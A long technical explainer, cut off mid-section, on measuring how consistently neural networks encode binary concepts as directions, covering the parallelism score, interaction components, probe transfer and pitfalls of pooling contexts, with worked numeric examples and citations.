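# Measuring disentanglement of binary concepts in neural network representations

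## Binary concepts, conditions and directions in a network's activations

Each layer of a neural network represents an image or a sentence as a list of values, one for each artificial neuron, and later layers compute from those values. The same list usually encodes several yes/no facts about the input, such as whether the object in a picture is a square or a circle and whether it is red or blue. The change in values that distinguishes a square from a circle may be the same for both colours, or it may be quite different for red and blue objects. Researchers call the concepts *disentangled* when the change stays the same. Neuroscientists, who study the same question in brain recordings, call such a representation *abstract*. Several measures quantify this property, but they do not always agree because they test for different things.

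### Points, differences and probes

The list of values is an *activation vector*. With N neurons, it is a point in an N-dimensional *activation space*, which has one axis per neuron. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes brain activity the same way, with each axis showing the activity of one biological neuron.

A *binary concept* is a property of the input with two values, written +1 and −1. Let s stand for shape (+1 for square, −1 for circle) and c for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). A *condition* is a setting of all the concepts, such as "red square", so two concepts give four conditions and k concepts give 2^k. A concept's *context* is the setting of all the other concepts, so shape has two contexts here, red and blue.

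Inputs in the same condition still differ. A red square may be large or small, on the left or on the right, and its activation vector changes accordingly. The vectors of one condition therefore form a cloud, and the *condition mean* is the average of those vectors. Using only the means simplifies the geometry but ignores how widely each cloud spreads and in which directions.

The *conditional difference vector* of shape in the red context is the mean activation for red squares minus the mean activation for red circles. It shows how shape affects the activations when colour is held fixed. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) extend this to k concepts by fixing k − 1 of them and taking the vector that separates the mean when the remaining concept is +1 from the mean when it is −1.

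The usual way to compare two such vectors is the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a cosine of 1. The parallelism score, the most direct of the measures, is an average of such cosines.

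A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a concept's label from the activations. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Its boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane beyond that). The weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary, which researchers commonly take as the concept's direction. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard ways of finding this direction. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of the −1 examples from that of the +1 examples and scales the result to length 1. Logistic regression searches for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability.

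The two methods can give different directions. For a single pair of conditions with noise that spreads equally in every direction, the classifier's weight vector lines up with the vector between the two means, as Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) point out in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. If the noise spreads more in some directions than in others, the two vectors can differ in direction.

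### Why successful decoding does not settle the question

If a linear probe trained on a network's activations classifies shape accurately, then a flat boundary can separate squares from circles, but shape may still have either one direction or several. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, illustrate this with handwritten digits and the concepts of parity (odd or even) and magnitude (small or large). The four condition means may sit at the corners of a square or a tetrahedron, and a linear probe decodes both concepts equally well from either arrangement.

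Coordinates make it easy to check, here with shape and colour and three neurons:

| Condition | Means on a flat square | Means on a tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| red square | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| blue square | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| red circle | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| blue circle | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In both columns, the first coordinate is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies shape correctly in both arrangements, with the same margin, and a probe that uses only the second does the same for colour.

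On the flat square, the conditional difference vector from circle to square is (2, 0, 0) for both red and blue objects. On the tetrahedron, it is (2, 0, 2) for red objects and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones. These two vectors are at right angles, so the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects does not separate them among blue ones.

The difference appears when a probe is tested on a combination missing from its training data. Suppose it learns shape from red objects only and places its boundary halfway between the two red means. On the flat square, it then classifies all the blue objects correctly. On the tetrahedron, both blue means lie exactly on the boundary, so the probe performs at chance on blue objects. The probe trained on all four conditions did better only because it could find the one axis along which shape varies in the same way for red and blue objects.

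A tetrahedron is what one should expect from a code with no structure. Bernardi and colleagues note that if a large population of neurons responds to each condition at random, the resulting vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, and four such points form a nearly regular tetrahedron. This arrangement has an advantage over a square because its third coordinate separates red squares and blue circles from the other two conditions. No flat boundary can make that grouping (the "exclusive or" of shape and colour) when the means lie on a square.

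### Splitting the means into effects and an interaction

For two concepts, one formula covers both arrangements and everything in between:

mean(s, c) = m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d

Here m is the average of the four condition means. The vector a is the effect of shape, which the formula adds for squares and subtracts for circles, and b is the effect of colour. The vector d is the *interaction component*. Its sign depends on the product of the two concepts, so the formula adds it for red squares and blue circles and subtracts it for blue squares and red circles.

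Any four means whatever fit this formula, and in exactly one way. The mathematical name is the Walsh–Hadamard expansion, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a short proof. Across the four conditions, the patterns 1, s, c and s·c are each a list of four signs. Multiply any two different lists entry by entry and the products sum to zero, so the lists are independent, and four independent patterns suffice to describe any assignment of values to four conditions. The same fact yields the coefficients, each of which is a signed average of the means:

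- m = ¼ [mean(+1, +1) + mean(+1, −1) + mean(−1, +1) + mean(−1, −1)]
- a = ¼ [mean(+1, +1) + mean(+1, −1) − mean(−1, +1) − mean(−1, −1)]
- b = ¼ [mean(+1, +1) − mean(+1, −1) + mean(−1, +1) − mean(−1, −1)]
- d = ¼ [mean(+1, +1) − mean(+1, −1) − mean(−1, +1) + mean(−1, −1)]

With k concepts the expansion has 2^k terms, one for every subset of the concepts, including products of three or more.

So the formula assumes nothing about the network. The substantive claim, which may be true or false of a given layer, is that d is zero or small. Substituting s = +1 and s = −1 and subtracting gives the conditional difference vector of shape:

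mean(+1, c) − mean(−1, c) = 2a + 2c·d

If d is zero, the shape vector is 2a in both colours. Otherwise it points along a + d among red objects and along a − d among blue ones. By the same argument, the colour vectors are 2b + 2s·d, so a single interaction component disturbs both concepts, usually the weaker one more. The flat square in the table has d = 0, while the tetrahedron has a d of the same length as a and b.

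Averaging over colour hides this. If red and blue are equally represented within each shape, the mean over squares minus the mean over circles is 2a, whatever the value of d. This gives a pooled "shape direction" even when the difference between squares and circles points in another direction for both colours.

An example between the two extremes is more useful than either, and the following one serves for the calculations on each measure. Let m be zero and

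a = (2, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), d = (0, 0, 1).

Shape then has a strong effect, and colour has an effect half as long, equal in length to the interaction component. The four condition means are:

| Shape s | Colour c | Sum | Condition mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (square) | +1 (red) | a + b + d | (2, 1, 1) |
| +1 (square) | −1 (blue) | a − b − d | (2, −1, −1) |
| −1 (circle) | +1 (red) | −a + b − d | (−2, 1, −1) |
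| −1 (circle) | −1 (blue) | −a − b + d | (−2, −1, 1) |

### What "disentangled" can mean

Ostojic and Fusi define a disentangled representation as one that encodes two variables along orthogonal directions, so that the representation of one does not vary with the other. This definition combines two properties that can occur separately. First, each concept's directions are parallel across its contexts, which for two concepts means d = 0. Second, the directions of different concepts, a and b, are orthogonal.

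The running example has separate directions but not parallel ones, because a and b are orthogonal but d is not zero. In the reverse case, d = 0 and a is still (2, 0, 0), but b = (1, 1, 0). The means now form a parallelogram, and shape has the same direction in both colours, but changing the colour also shifts every point along that direction. A probe that learns shape from the red means, (3, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 1. The mean of the blue squares, (1, −1, 0), lies on that boundary. Bernardi and colleagues warn that parallel directions do not guarantee that a classifier trained under one condition will work under another.

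Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that one demanding kind of transfer requires both properties. For two binary concepts, linear probes are fitted by gradient descent, with the logistic loss, on any three of the four conditions. The probes must classify the missing condition correctly and assign the same probabilities whichever three conditions were used to fit them. A representation meets these requirements if and only if d = 0 and a and b are orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues treat the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation. A network can miss it slightly and still classify the fourth condition correctly, which is one reason to want graded measures and not just a yes-or-no test.

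A stricter definition of disentanglement requires each concept to have its own neuron, so it depends on how the concept directions line up with the neuron axes. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) uses a single-neuron metric called DCI, for which a disentanglement score of 1 means that each dimension of the representation predicts only one attribute. Rotating the running example by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two neurons changes a to roughly (1.41, 1.41, 0) and b to (−0.71, 0.71, 0), so both neurons respond to both concepts. All lengths and angles stay the same, and a linear probe works equally well because its weights can rotate too.

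Ostojic and Fusi call a representation "aligned" only when different groups of neurons encode different variables. In their monkey recordings, Bernardi and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to a single variable, so a test for such neurons would have missed any consistent directions in the population's activity.

### Why consistent directions matter

People who work with language models use concept directions as probes to detect things such as harmful requests. They also use them as *steering vectors*, which are fixed vectors they add to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour towards or away from, say, refusal. In both cases, the direction comes from one set of examples and has to work on others.

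The direction a probe finds often does not represent the concept it was trained to detect. Karlekar and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemma-2B to distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were simple phrases ("The grandfather") and 95% of plural subjects contained a relative clause. The difference-in-means probe scored 93.3% on test data with the same imbalance, 50.0% on balanced data and 6.0% on data with the imbalance reversed. A classifier that used only the sentence construction would score about 95%, 50% and 5%, so the probe's direction in effect represented construction rather than number.

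The decomposition shows how this can happen without any interaction. If s is the concept and c is a context that matches it 95% of the time, the pooled difference of means is 2a + 1.8b. When b is much longer than a, the probe mostly tracks the context. Karlekar and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, which comes from a spurious correlation in the data, from the case where the model encodes the concept differently in different contexts. Only the second case involves d. Conditional difference vectors distinguish the two cases because b cancels out of them.

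The causes of other failures are harder to identify. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency were scored on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.587 on data similar to their training data and 0.379 on a new collection of texts. The paper attributes the drop to spurious correlations with language and topic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activation probes also performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

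Transfer does not need a perfectly fixed direction, however. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers probes for harmful requests that were trained on a base model and then applied to two of its successors, in four model families. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of about 0.82). The decision threshold failed to carry over from one dataset to another. We would expect this from the parallelogram, though other shifts in the data could also cause it.

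Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each training pair gives a difference between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose differences had higher cosine similarity with one another.

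## Comparing one concept's direction across two contexts

When there are only two concepts, each has two contexts, so its parallelism score is a single cosine. For shape, the score is the cosine between two difference vectors, the square mean minus the circle mean among red objects and the same difference among blue objects.

The running example gives:

- red: (2, 1, 1) − (−2, 1, −1) = (4, 0, 2)
- blue: (2, −1, −1) − (−2, −1, 1) = (4, 0, −2)
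- cosine: (16 − 4) / (√20 · √20) = 12/20 = 0.6

The two shape vectors are therefore about 53 degrees apart. For colour, we hold the shape fixed and subtract blue from red. The difference is (0, 2, 2) for squares and (0, 2, −2) for circles, and their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0. The same four points score 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour, so a score describes one concept in a representation, not the representation as a whole.

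Bernardi and colleagues used this score on their monkey recordings. Yang and colleagues use the same cosine and call it the "abstraction score". The score stays the same if you double every activation or add a constant vector to all of them, because the constant cancels in the subtractions.

Wang and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the dot products between the activations for pairs of inputs. Yang and colleagues show that four dot products between condition means are enough to compute it if m, a, b and d are at right angles to one another. In the running example, the dot product of a mean with itself is 6. It is 2 for two conditions that share only their shape, −4 for two that share only their colour, and −4 for two that share neither. Sharing a shape therefore raises the dot product by 10 when the colours match (from −4 to 6) and by 6 when they differ (from −4 to 2).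 The score is the ratio of these two increases, 6/10.

### The score in terms of the effect and the interaction

The conditional difference vectors of shape are 2(a + d) for red objects and 2(a − d) for blue ones. The factors of 2 cancel in the cosine. The dot product of a + d and a − d is |a|² − |d|², since the cross terms cancel. The squared lengths are |a|² + |d|² + 2a·d and |a|² + |d|² − 2a·d, and multiplying them gives a difference of two squares. So

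score = (|a|² − |d|²) / √[(|a|² + |d|²)² − 4(a·d)²]

For colour, b replaces a. If a and d are at right angles, then a·d = 0 and the formula simplifies to

score = (|a|² − |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²) = (1 − v) / (1 + v), where v = |d|² / |a|²

Yang and colleagues write it in this second form and call v an inverse signal-to-noise ratio. The "noise" is the interaction component, a systematic part of the condition means that would remain even with unlimited data. In the running example, v is 1/4 for shape and 1 for colour, which again gives 0.6 and 0.

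| Length of d relative to a (at right angles) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.60 |

Because v is a ratio of squared lengths, a small interaction barely lowers the score. Even at a score of 0.9, the interaction component is 23% as long as the shape effect, and the shape vectors are 26 degrees apart.

If a and d are not at right angles, the denominator shrinks and the score moves further from zero. Suppose d in the running example is (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead of (0, 0, 1). Its length is still 1, but the shape vectors become (5.2, 0, 1.6) and (2.8, 0, −1.6), and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.68. The part of d that lies along a changes only how long the shape vectors are along their common direction, while the rest of d makes them point in different directions. The sign of the score depends only on whether a or d is longer.

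### Scores of 1, 0 and −1

A score of 1 means that the two difference vectors point the same way. This happens when d is zero, or when d is shorter than a and lies along the same line. With a = (2, 0, 0) and d = (1, 0, 0), the shape vector is (6, 0, 0) for red objects and (2, 0, 0) for blue ones. The network separates the shapes three times as widely when the objects are red, but shape still scores 1. The interaction does change the colour score. With b = (0, 1, 0), the colour vectors are (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0), so colour scores 0. The scores guarantee that d is zero only when both concepts score 1 and a and b lie along different lines.

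A score of 1 for both concepts also does not guarantee that the network separates them. If d is zero and a and b are the same vector, shape and colour both score 1, yet blue squares and red circles have identical means. Detecting this requires comparing a with b, which the orthogonality measures do.

A score of 0 means that the difference vectors are at right angles, as they are on the tetrahedron. A random code therefore also scores close to 0, but a linear probe can still decode both concepts from it. So good task performance does not guarantee a high score, as Wang and colleagues point out.

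At −1, the direction reverses between contexts, so the direction from circle to square among red objects is the direction from square to circle among blue ones. This requires d to lie along the same line as a and be longer, or a to be zero. A well-known experiment probably contains a case. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% in the fourth layer.

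Let s be the colour of a stone and c the player to move. Whether the stone is "mine" depends on the product s·c. If the network encodes ownership along a fixed direction, the vector from white to black reverses with every turn, so stone colour should score close to −1.

In the decomposition, replacing the concept s with the product s·c swaps a and d in the formula, which changes only the sign of the score. A concept that scores −0.9 would therefore score 0.9 after this relabelling. A strongly negative score suggests that the network has a consistent direction for s·c rather than for s, the concept the researcher chose.

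The score is undefined if one of the difference vectors is zero, as when a layer distinguishes squares from circles only among red objects (a = d). With real data, sampling error would make that vector small but nonzero, and the cosine would depend on the direction of the error.

### The positive cone of the linear representation hypothesis

Language-model researchers reached the same condition from a different starting point. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes this idea precise using counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in only one concept. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations of two binary concepts, gender and language. A language model stores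 an output vector for each word and predicts the next word by comparing these vectors with a vector for the text so far.

The *positive cone* of a vector v is the set of its positive multiples, αv with α > 0, which forms a ray from the origin. Park and colleagues define a concept as having a linear representation among the output vectors if the differences of all its counterfactual pairs lie in one positive cone. So "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" may differ in length but must point in the same direction. Requiring only that the differences lie on one line through the origin would be too permissive, because they could then point in opposite directions.

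Given this condition, they prove that the same direction determines the model's choice within every pair. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds are a linear function of the text vector. The log-odds for "roi" and "reine" are also linear, with the same direction and possibly a different scale.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) states the definition in terms closer to the ones used here. It requires that the difference between the representations for a concept's two values, with all other concepts fixed, lie in the same cone for every setting of those other concepts. These differences are conditional difference vectors, except that the definition applies to the vectors themselves, while the parallelism score applies to averages over inputs.

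Yang and colleagues prove that two nonzero difference vectors meet the cone condition exactly when their score is 1. Scale both vectors to length 1 and call the results u and w. Then

|u − w|² = 1 + 1 − 2u·w = 2(1 − score)

If the score is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so u = w and both original vectors are positive multiples of u. Conversely, if both are positive multiples of one vector, the scaling factors cancel in the cosine, which then equals 1. The score is thus a graded version of a yes-or-no definition, under which the two vectors either point in the same direction or don't.

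Real models meet the definition only approximately, so we need a graded version. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb tense, gender and translation between languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair's difference onto it. These projections were clearly larger than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The differences therefore tend to point in a shared direction, but individual pairs vary around it. Averaging within each condition removes some of this variation, so the score for condition means can be near 1 even when the scores for individual pairs are not.

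Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, where the model compares text vectors with word vectors. The parallelism score can be computed at any layer, but a score of 1 in a middle layer doesn't carry the same guarantee about the output.

A change of coordinates can alter a score between −1 and 1, but not a score of exactly 1. Park and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible linear map to the word vectors, and a compensating map to the text vectors, without changing any predicted probability, so training does not determine the angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map keeps vectors on a common line, whereas in general only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve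 cosines. In the running example, doubling the third coordinate doubles d, which lowers the shape score from 0.6 to 0 and the colour score from 0 to −0.6, but would leave a score of 1 unchanged.

### What goes wrong when contexts are pooled

It is easier to skip the sorting by colour and subtract the mean of all circles from the mean of all squares. The result then depends on the mix of colours in the data. If a fraction p of the squares and a fraction q of the circles are red, the pooled difference for shape is

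2a + 2(p − q)b + 2(p + q − 1)d

The second term appears when colour is correlated with shape, and the third when one colour is more common overall. For example, if 90% of both squares and circles are red, shape and colour are statistically independent, but the pooled difference is 2a + 1.6d, which is tilted towards the shape vector for red objects.

Now suppose that half of the inputs are square and half are red, but shape and colour agree in 90% of them, so that most squares are red and most circles are blue. The pooled difference is 2a + 1.6b for shape and 2b + 1.6a for colour. In the running example, these are (4, 1.6, 0) and (3.2, 2, 0). Their cosine is 16 / (4.31 × 3.77) = 0.98, although a and b are at right angles. The pooled colour vector is closer to a, the effect of shape, than to b, the effect of colour. The interaction component cancels out in both vectors, so the pooled differences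 miss the network's interaction between shape and colour, as well as showing an overlap that the network does not have.

Much weaker correlations also distort the comparison:

| Inputs in which shape and colour agree | Cosine between the pooled differences |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.98 |

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens with real images. It studies concept directions in image classifiers using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels. The paper's baseline method fits the activations as a linear function of one label at a time, which for a yes/no label gives a vector in the same direction as the pooled difference. Labels that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", received similar directions. Adding the "necktie" direction to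 the internal code of an image generator gave the edited faces moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled and warns that anyone who uses one to measure a model's sensitivity to a concept unknowingly includes its sensitivity to the concept entangled with it.

Erogullari and colleagues correct the problem with a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts towards right angles. The directions became almost perfectly orthogonal, and on average they separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. With the new necktie direction, the generator added neckties with much less effect on other features. The penalty works for editing, but using it for measurement would be circular, because it produces right angles whether or not the network has them. For example, if a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), the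 effects have a cosine of 0.71, so a method that gives 0 has removed a real property of the representation.

Comparing inputs within one context avoids the confusion. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is mostly about men. A probe for language could learn to use gender as well. The words in a pair such as "king" and "roi" have the same gender, so gender cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from the other's, just as b cancels in the conditional difference vectors of shape.

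If a single direction per concept is needed, for example to compare shape with colour, the remedy is to weight the contexts equally. Compute the four condition means first, then average the conditional difference vectors:

½ [2(a + d) + 2(a − d)] = 2a

The running example gives (4, 0, 0) for shape and (0, 2, 0) for colour, with a cosine of 0, even if shape and colour agree in 90% of the inputs. Weighting each input by the inverse of its condition's frequency has the same effect, as does drawing equal numbers of inputs from each condition, apart from sampling error. Wang and colleagues assume this balance in their theory, with equally many examples per class. But d still cannot be seen in the average, which does not replace the cosine between contexts.

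Conditioning cannot remove the influence of unlabelled properties. If squares tend to be large and circles small, equally so in both colours, both shape vectors contain the same contribution from size, which makes them more alike. In the running example, if size changes a fourth neuron's activation by 4 and matches shape in 75% of inputs, the shape score rises from 0.6 to 0.78. If squares tend to be large only among red objects, the size contribution differs between the two vectors and can lower the score.

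A network can also mix two concepts because they were correlated in its training data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models to study such correlations. Their motivating example is foot length and body height, which a network might merge into a single "size". In one experiment, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in the training images. The model that scored best of 180 on a standard disentanglement metric still mixed the two properties in two of its internal dimensions. Balancing the inputs used for measurement would not remove this mixing, nor should it, because the mixing is a property of the network. The mixing may not lower the parallelism score, because two concepts that share one "size" direction can both score 1.

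### Rare and missing conditions

Equal weighting makes the shape vectors noisier when a condition is rare. With 1,000 inputs and 90% agreement, there are 450 red squares and 450 blue circles but only 50 red circles and 50 blue squares. Each shape vector depends on one of the groups of 50. If the activations vary equally within all conditions, the variance of the sampling error in each shape vector is nearly three times what it would be with 250 inputs per condition. Giving the 50 inputs more weight does not reduce this error, because it adds no information. Sampling error usually lowers a high cosine between the two shape vectors.

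The best remedy is to obtain more inputs of the rare kind. One can recolour the objects in rendered images, or change a single word in a text, as in "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Such edits also balance the conditions, because every input has a counterpart. But Park and colleagues note that prompts that change only the intended concept are hard to find. If no new inputs can be obtained, the score should be reported with the number of inputs in each condition.

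If a condition is missing altogether, the two-context score cannot be computed. Without blue squares, for example, there is a shape vector for red objects but none for blue ones, and a colour vector for circles but none for squares. Three means cannot determine the four vectors m, a, b and d. One could fill the gap by assuming that the effects add up:

mean(blue square) = mean(red square) + mean(blue circle) − mean(red circle)

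But this sets d to zero, so both concepts score 1 for any network. A pooled probe doesn't solve the problem either, because it still has no information about blue squares. With three or more concepts, some complete pairs of contexts may remain, and we can average the score over those.

Sometimes the missing condition cannot exist. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot be translated into both languages at once. English, French and Russian are three values of one property, language, so more data would not turn them into two binary concepts with four conditions.

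## Averaging over many contexts, pairings and concepts

A third concept gives every concept four contexts instead of two. Suppose the objects also vary in size, with z = +1 for large and −1 for small. Shape then has four difference vectors, one each for large red, small red, large blue and small blue objects. The parallelism score of shape is the average of the cosines between the six pairs of these vectors.

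Wang and colleagues give the formula for any number of concepts. With k concepts, each concept has n = 2^(k−1) contexts. The difference vector of concept i in context α is

Δᵢ(α) = mean(concept i at +1, the others at α) − mean(concept i at −1, the others at α)

and the score of concept i is the average cosine over all pairs of different contexts:

PSᵢ = 1/[n(n − 1)] · Σ cos(Δᵢ(α), Δᵢ(β)), summed over all α ≠ β

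The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is n(n − 1) and not half of it. Wang and colleagues then average over the concepts to get one score for the whole representation:

PS = (PS₁ + PS₂ + … + PSₖ) / k

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* describes the same procedure in words, but only up to the score of a single concept. The number of cosines grows quickly:

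| Concepts | Conditions | Difference vectors per concept | Cosines per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 130,816 |

### A shortcut through the average direction

There is no need to compute all these cosines. Scale each of a concept's n difference vectors to length 1, call the results v₁, …, vₙ, and let u be their average. The squared length of their sum is n²|u|². Multiplying out the same sum gives n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of two different vectors, which are the cosines. So

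n²|u|² = n + n(n − 1) · PS

and therefore

PS = (n|u|² − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten concepts, one adds up 512 vectors instead of computing 130,816 cosines.

Neuroscientists use the same identity to study brain rhythms. They treat each phase of a rhythm as a unit vector in a plane and call the length of the average vector the phase-locking value. With few observations this length is too large, because even random directions do not cancel completely. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* corrects the squared value with the formula above, where n is the number of time points. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* computes the equivalent quantity by averaging the off-diagonal entries of the matrix of dot products.

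The identity also implies that PS cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), because |u|² cannot be negative. This minimum is −1 for two contexts, −1/3 for four and −1/7 for eight. A score of −0.3 is therefore mildly negative with two concepts (two contexts) but close to the minimum with three concepts (four contexts).

Scores from experiments with different numbers of concepts are hard to compare for another reason too. With three concepts, the shape vectors are

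2(a + c·d + z·e + c·z·f)

where d is the interaction of shape with colour, e its interaction with size, and f the interaction of all three. The effects of colour and size, and the interaction between those two, cancel in the subtraction. If a, d, e and f are at right angles to one another, all four vectors have the same length. Each interaction has a plus sign in half of the contexts and a minus sign in the other half, so only a survives in the average. Let v be the total squared length of the interactions divided by |a|². Then |u|² = 1/(1 + v), and the identity gives

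PS = [1 − v/(n − 1)] / (1 + v)

For n = 2 this is the two-context formula. If we also label size as a third concept in the running example, and size does not interact with shape or colour, v is still 1/4 for shape and 1 for colour. But the shape score rises from 0.6 to 0.73 and the colour score from 0 to 0.33, because the averages now include pairs of contexts that differ only in size, and the cosine for those pairs is 1. More such concepts would push the scores towards 0.8 for shape and 0.5 for colour.

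### What the averages hide

Suppose that a concept's vector points one way in two contexts and the opposite way in the other two. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are −1, so the score is −2/6 = −1/3, the lowest possible. The Othello network's stone colours would look like this if we added a concept that the network ignored. With two contexts, a score of −1 reveals the reversal, but with four contexts a score of −1/3 can also come from vectors that never reverse. Very different arrangements share other scores as well:

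| Four difference vectors | Six cosines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two one way, two the opposite way | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1/3 |
| Towards the corners of a regular tetrahedron | all −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Three the same way, one the opposite way | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| All at right angles | all 0 | 0 |
| Three the same way, one at right angles to them | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| All 60 degrees apart | all 0.5 | 0.5 |

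The two arrangements that score 0 differ greatly in practice. When all four vectors are at right angles, as in a random code, a direction from one context is useless in the others. When three agree and one is reversed, a single direction works in three contexts and gives the wrong answer in the fourth. Only a score of 1 is unambiguous, because no cosine can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if every cosine is 1.

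Researchers should therefore show the matrix of cosines along with the average. For shape in the running example, with size added, it is:

| | Red, large | Red, small | Blue, large | Blue, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red, large** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Red, small** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Blue, large** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue, small** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The blocks show that the shape direction depends on colour and not on size, which can't be seen from the average of 0.73. With eight or sixteen contexts, the matrix is still readable if contexts that share a value are adjacent. With more contexts, one can group the pairs by the concepts in which they differ and average each group separately. In our example, the average is 0.6 for pairs that differ only in colour and 1 for pairs that differ only in size. Group averages can also be compared between experiments with different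 numbers of concepts, since the average for colour is still 0.6, as it was before we added size.

Averaging over concepts removes still more information. In the two-concept running example, shape scores 0.6 and colour 0, so the representation scores 0.3, the same as if both concepts scored 0.3. The average is harmless in the theory of Wang and colleagues, who prove that it equals 1 for their trained networks. For measurements on real networks, however, separate scores for each concept are more useful.

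### What is lost by scaling the vectors to length 1

The cosine gives every context the same weight, regardless of how well the network distinguishes the concept there. Suppose the shape vectors are (4, 0) in three contexts and (0, 0.1) in a fourth. Squares and circles are almost in the same place in the fourth context, but including it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

Bernardi and colleagues scale the vectors so that the measure depends only on direction. They note that a classifier may do badly even when the vectors are parallel if the test conditions are much closer together than the training conditions.

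To see what the scaling removes, leave the vectors as they are and compute

R = |average of the Δ's|² / average of |Δ|²

The average of the Δ's is 2a. In the average of |Δ|², the products of different components cancel because their signs balance across contexts, so R = 1/(1 + v) whether or not the components are at right angles. R is the share of the squared shape change that comes from the effect common to all contexts. Using R in place of |u|² in the identity puts it on the same scale as PS.

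In the earlier example with a = (2, 0, 0) and d = (1, 0, 0), the shape vectors differ only in length. PS is 1, but the unscaled version gives 0.6, the same as for d = (0, 0, 1), so it penalizes a difference in length as much as a difference in direction. This is a drawback when the question is about direction, and the simplest solution is to keep PS and list the length of each difference vector next to the matrix.

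### Trying every pairing

So far, we have computed each difference vector between two conditions that differ in only one concept. The original definition by Bernardi and colleagues does not require us to know which conditions to compare.

The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment saw four images in two contexts that alternated without warning. The correct action for every image changed with the context. To measure how the brain represents context, one could pair trials from the two contexts that share an image, but then the action also differs, or pair trials that share an action and reward, but then the image differs. Bernardi and colleagues saw no reason to prefer one pairing in advance. They also wanted to score all 35 ways of dividing their eight conditions into two groups of four. Most of these dichotomies don't correspond to a named variable, so there is no obvious way to pair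 the conditions in one group with those in the other.

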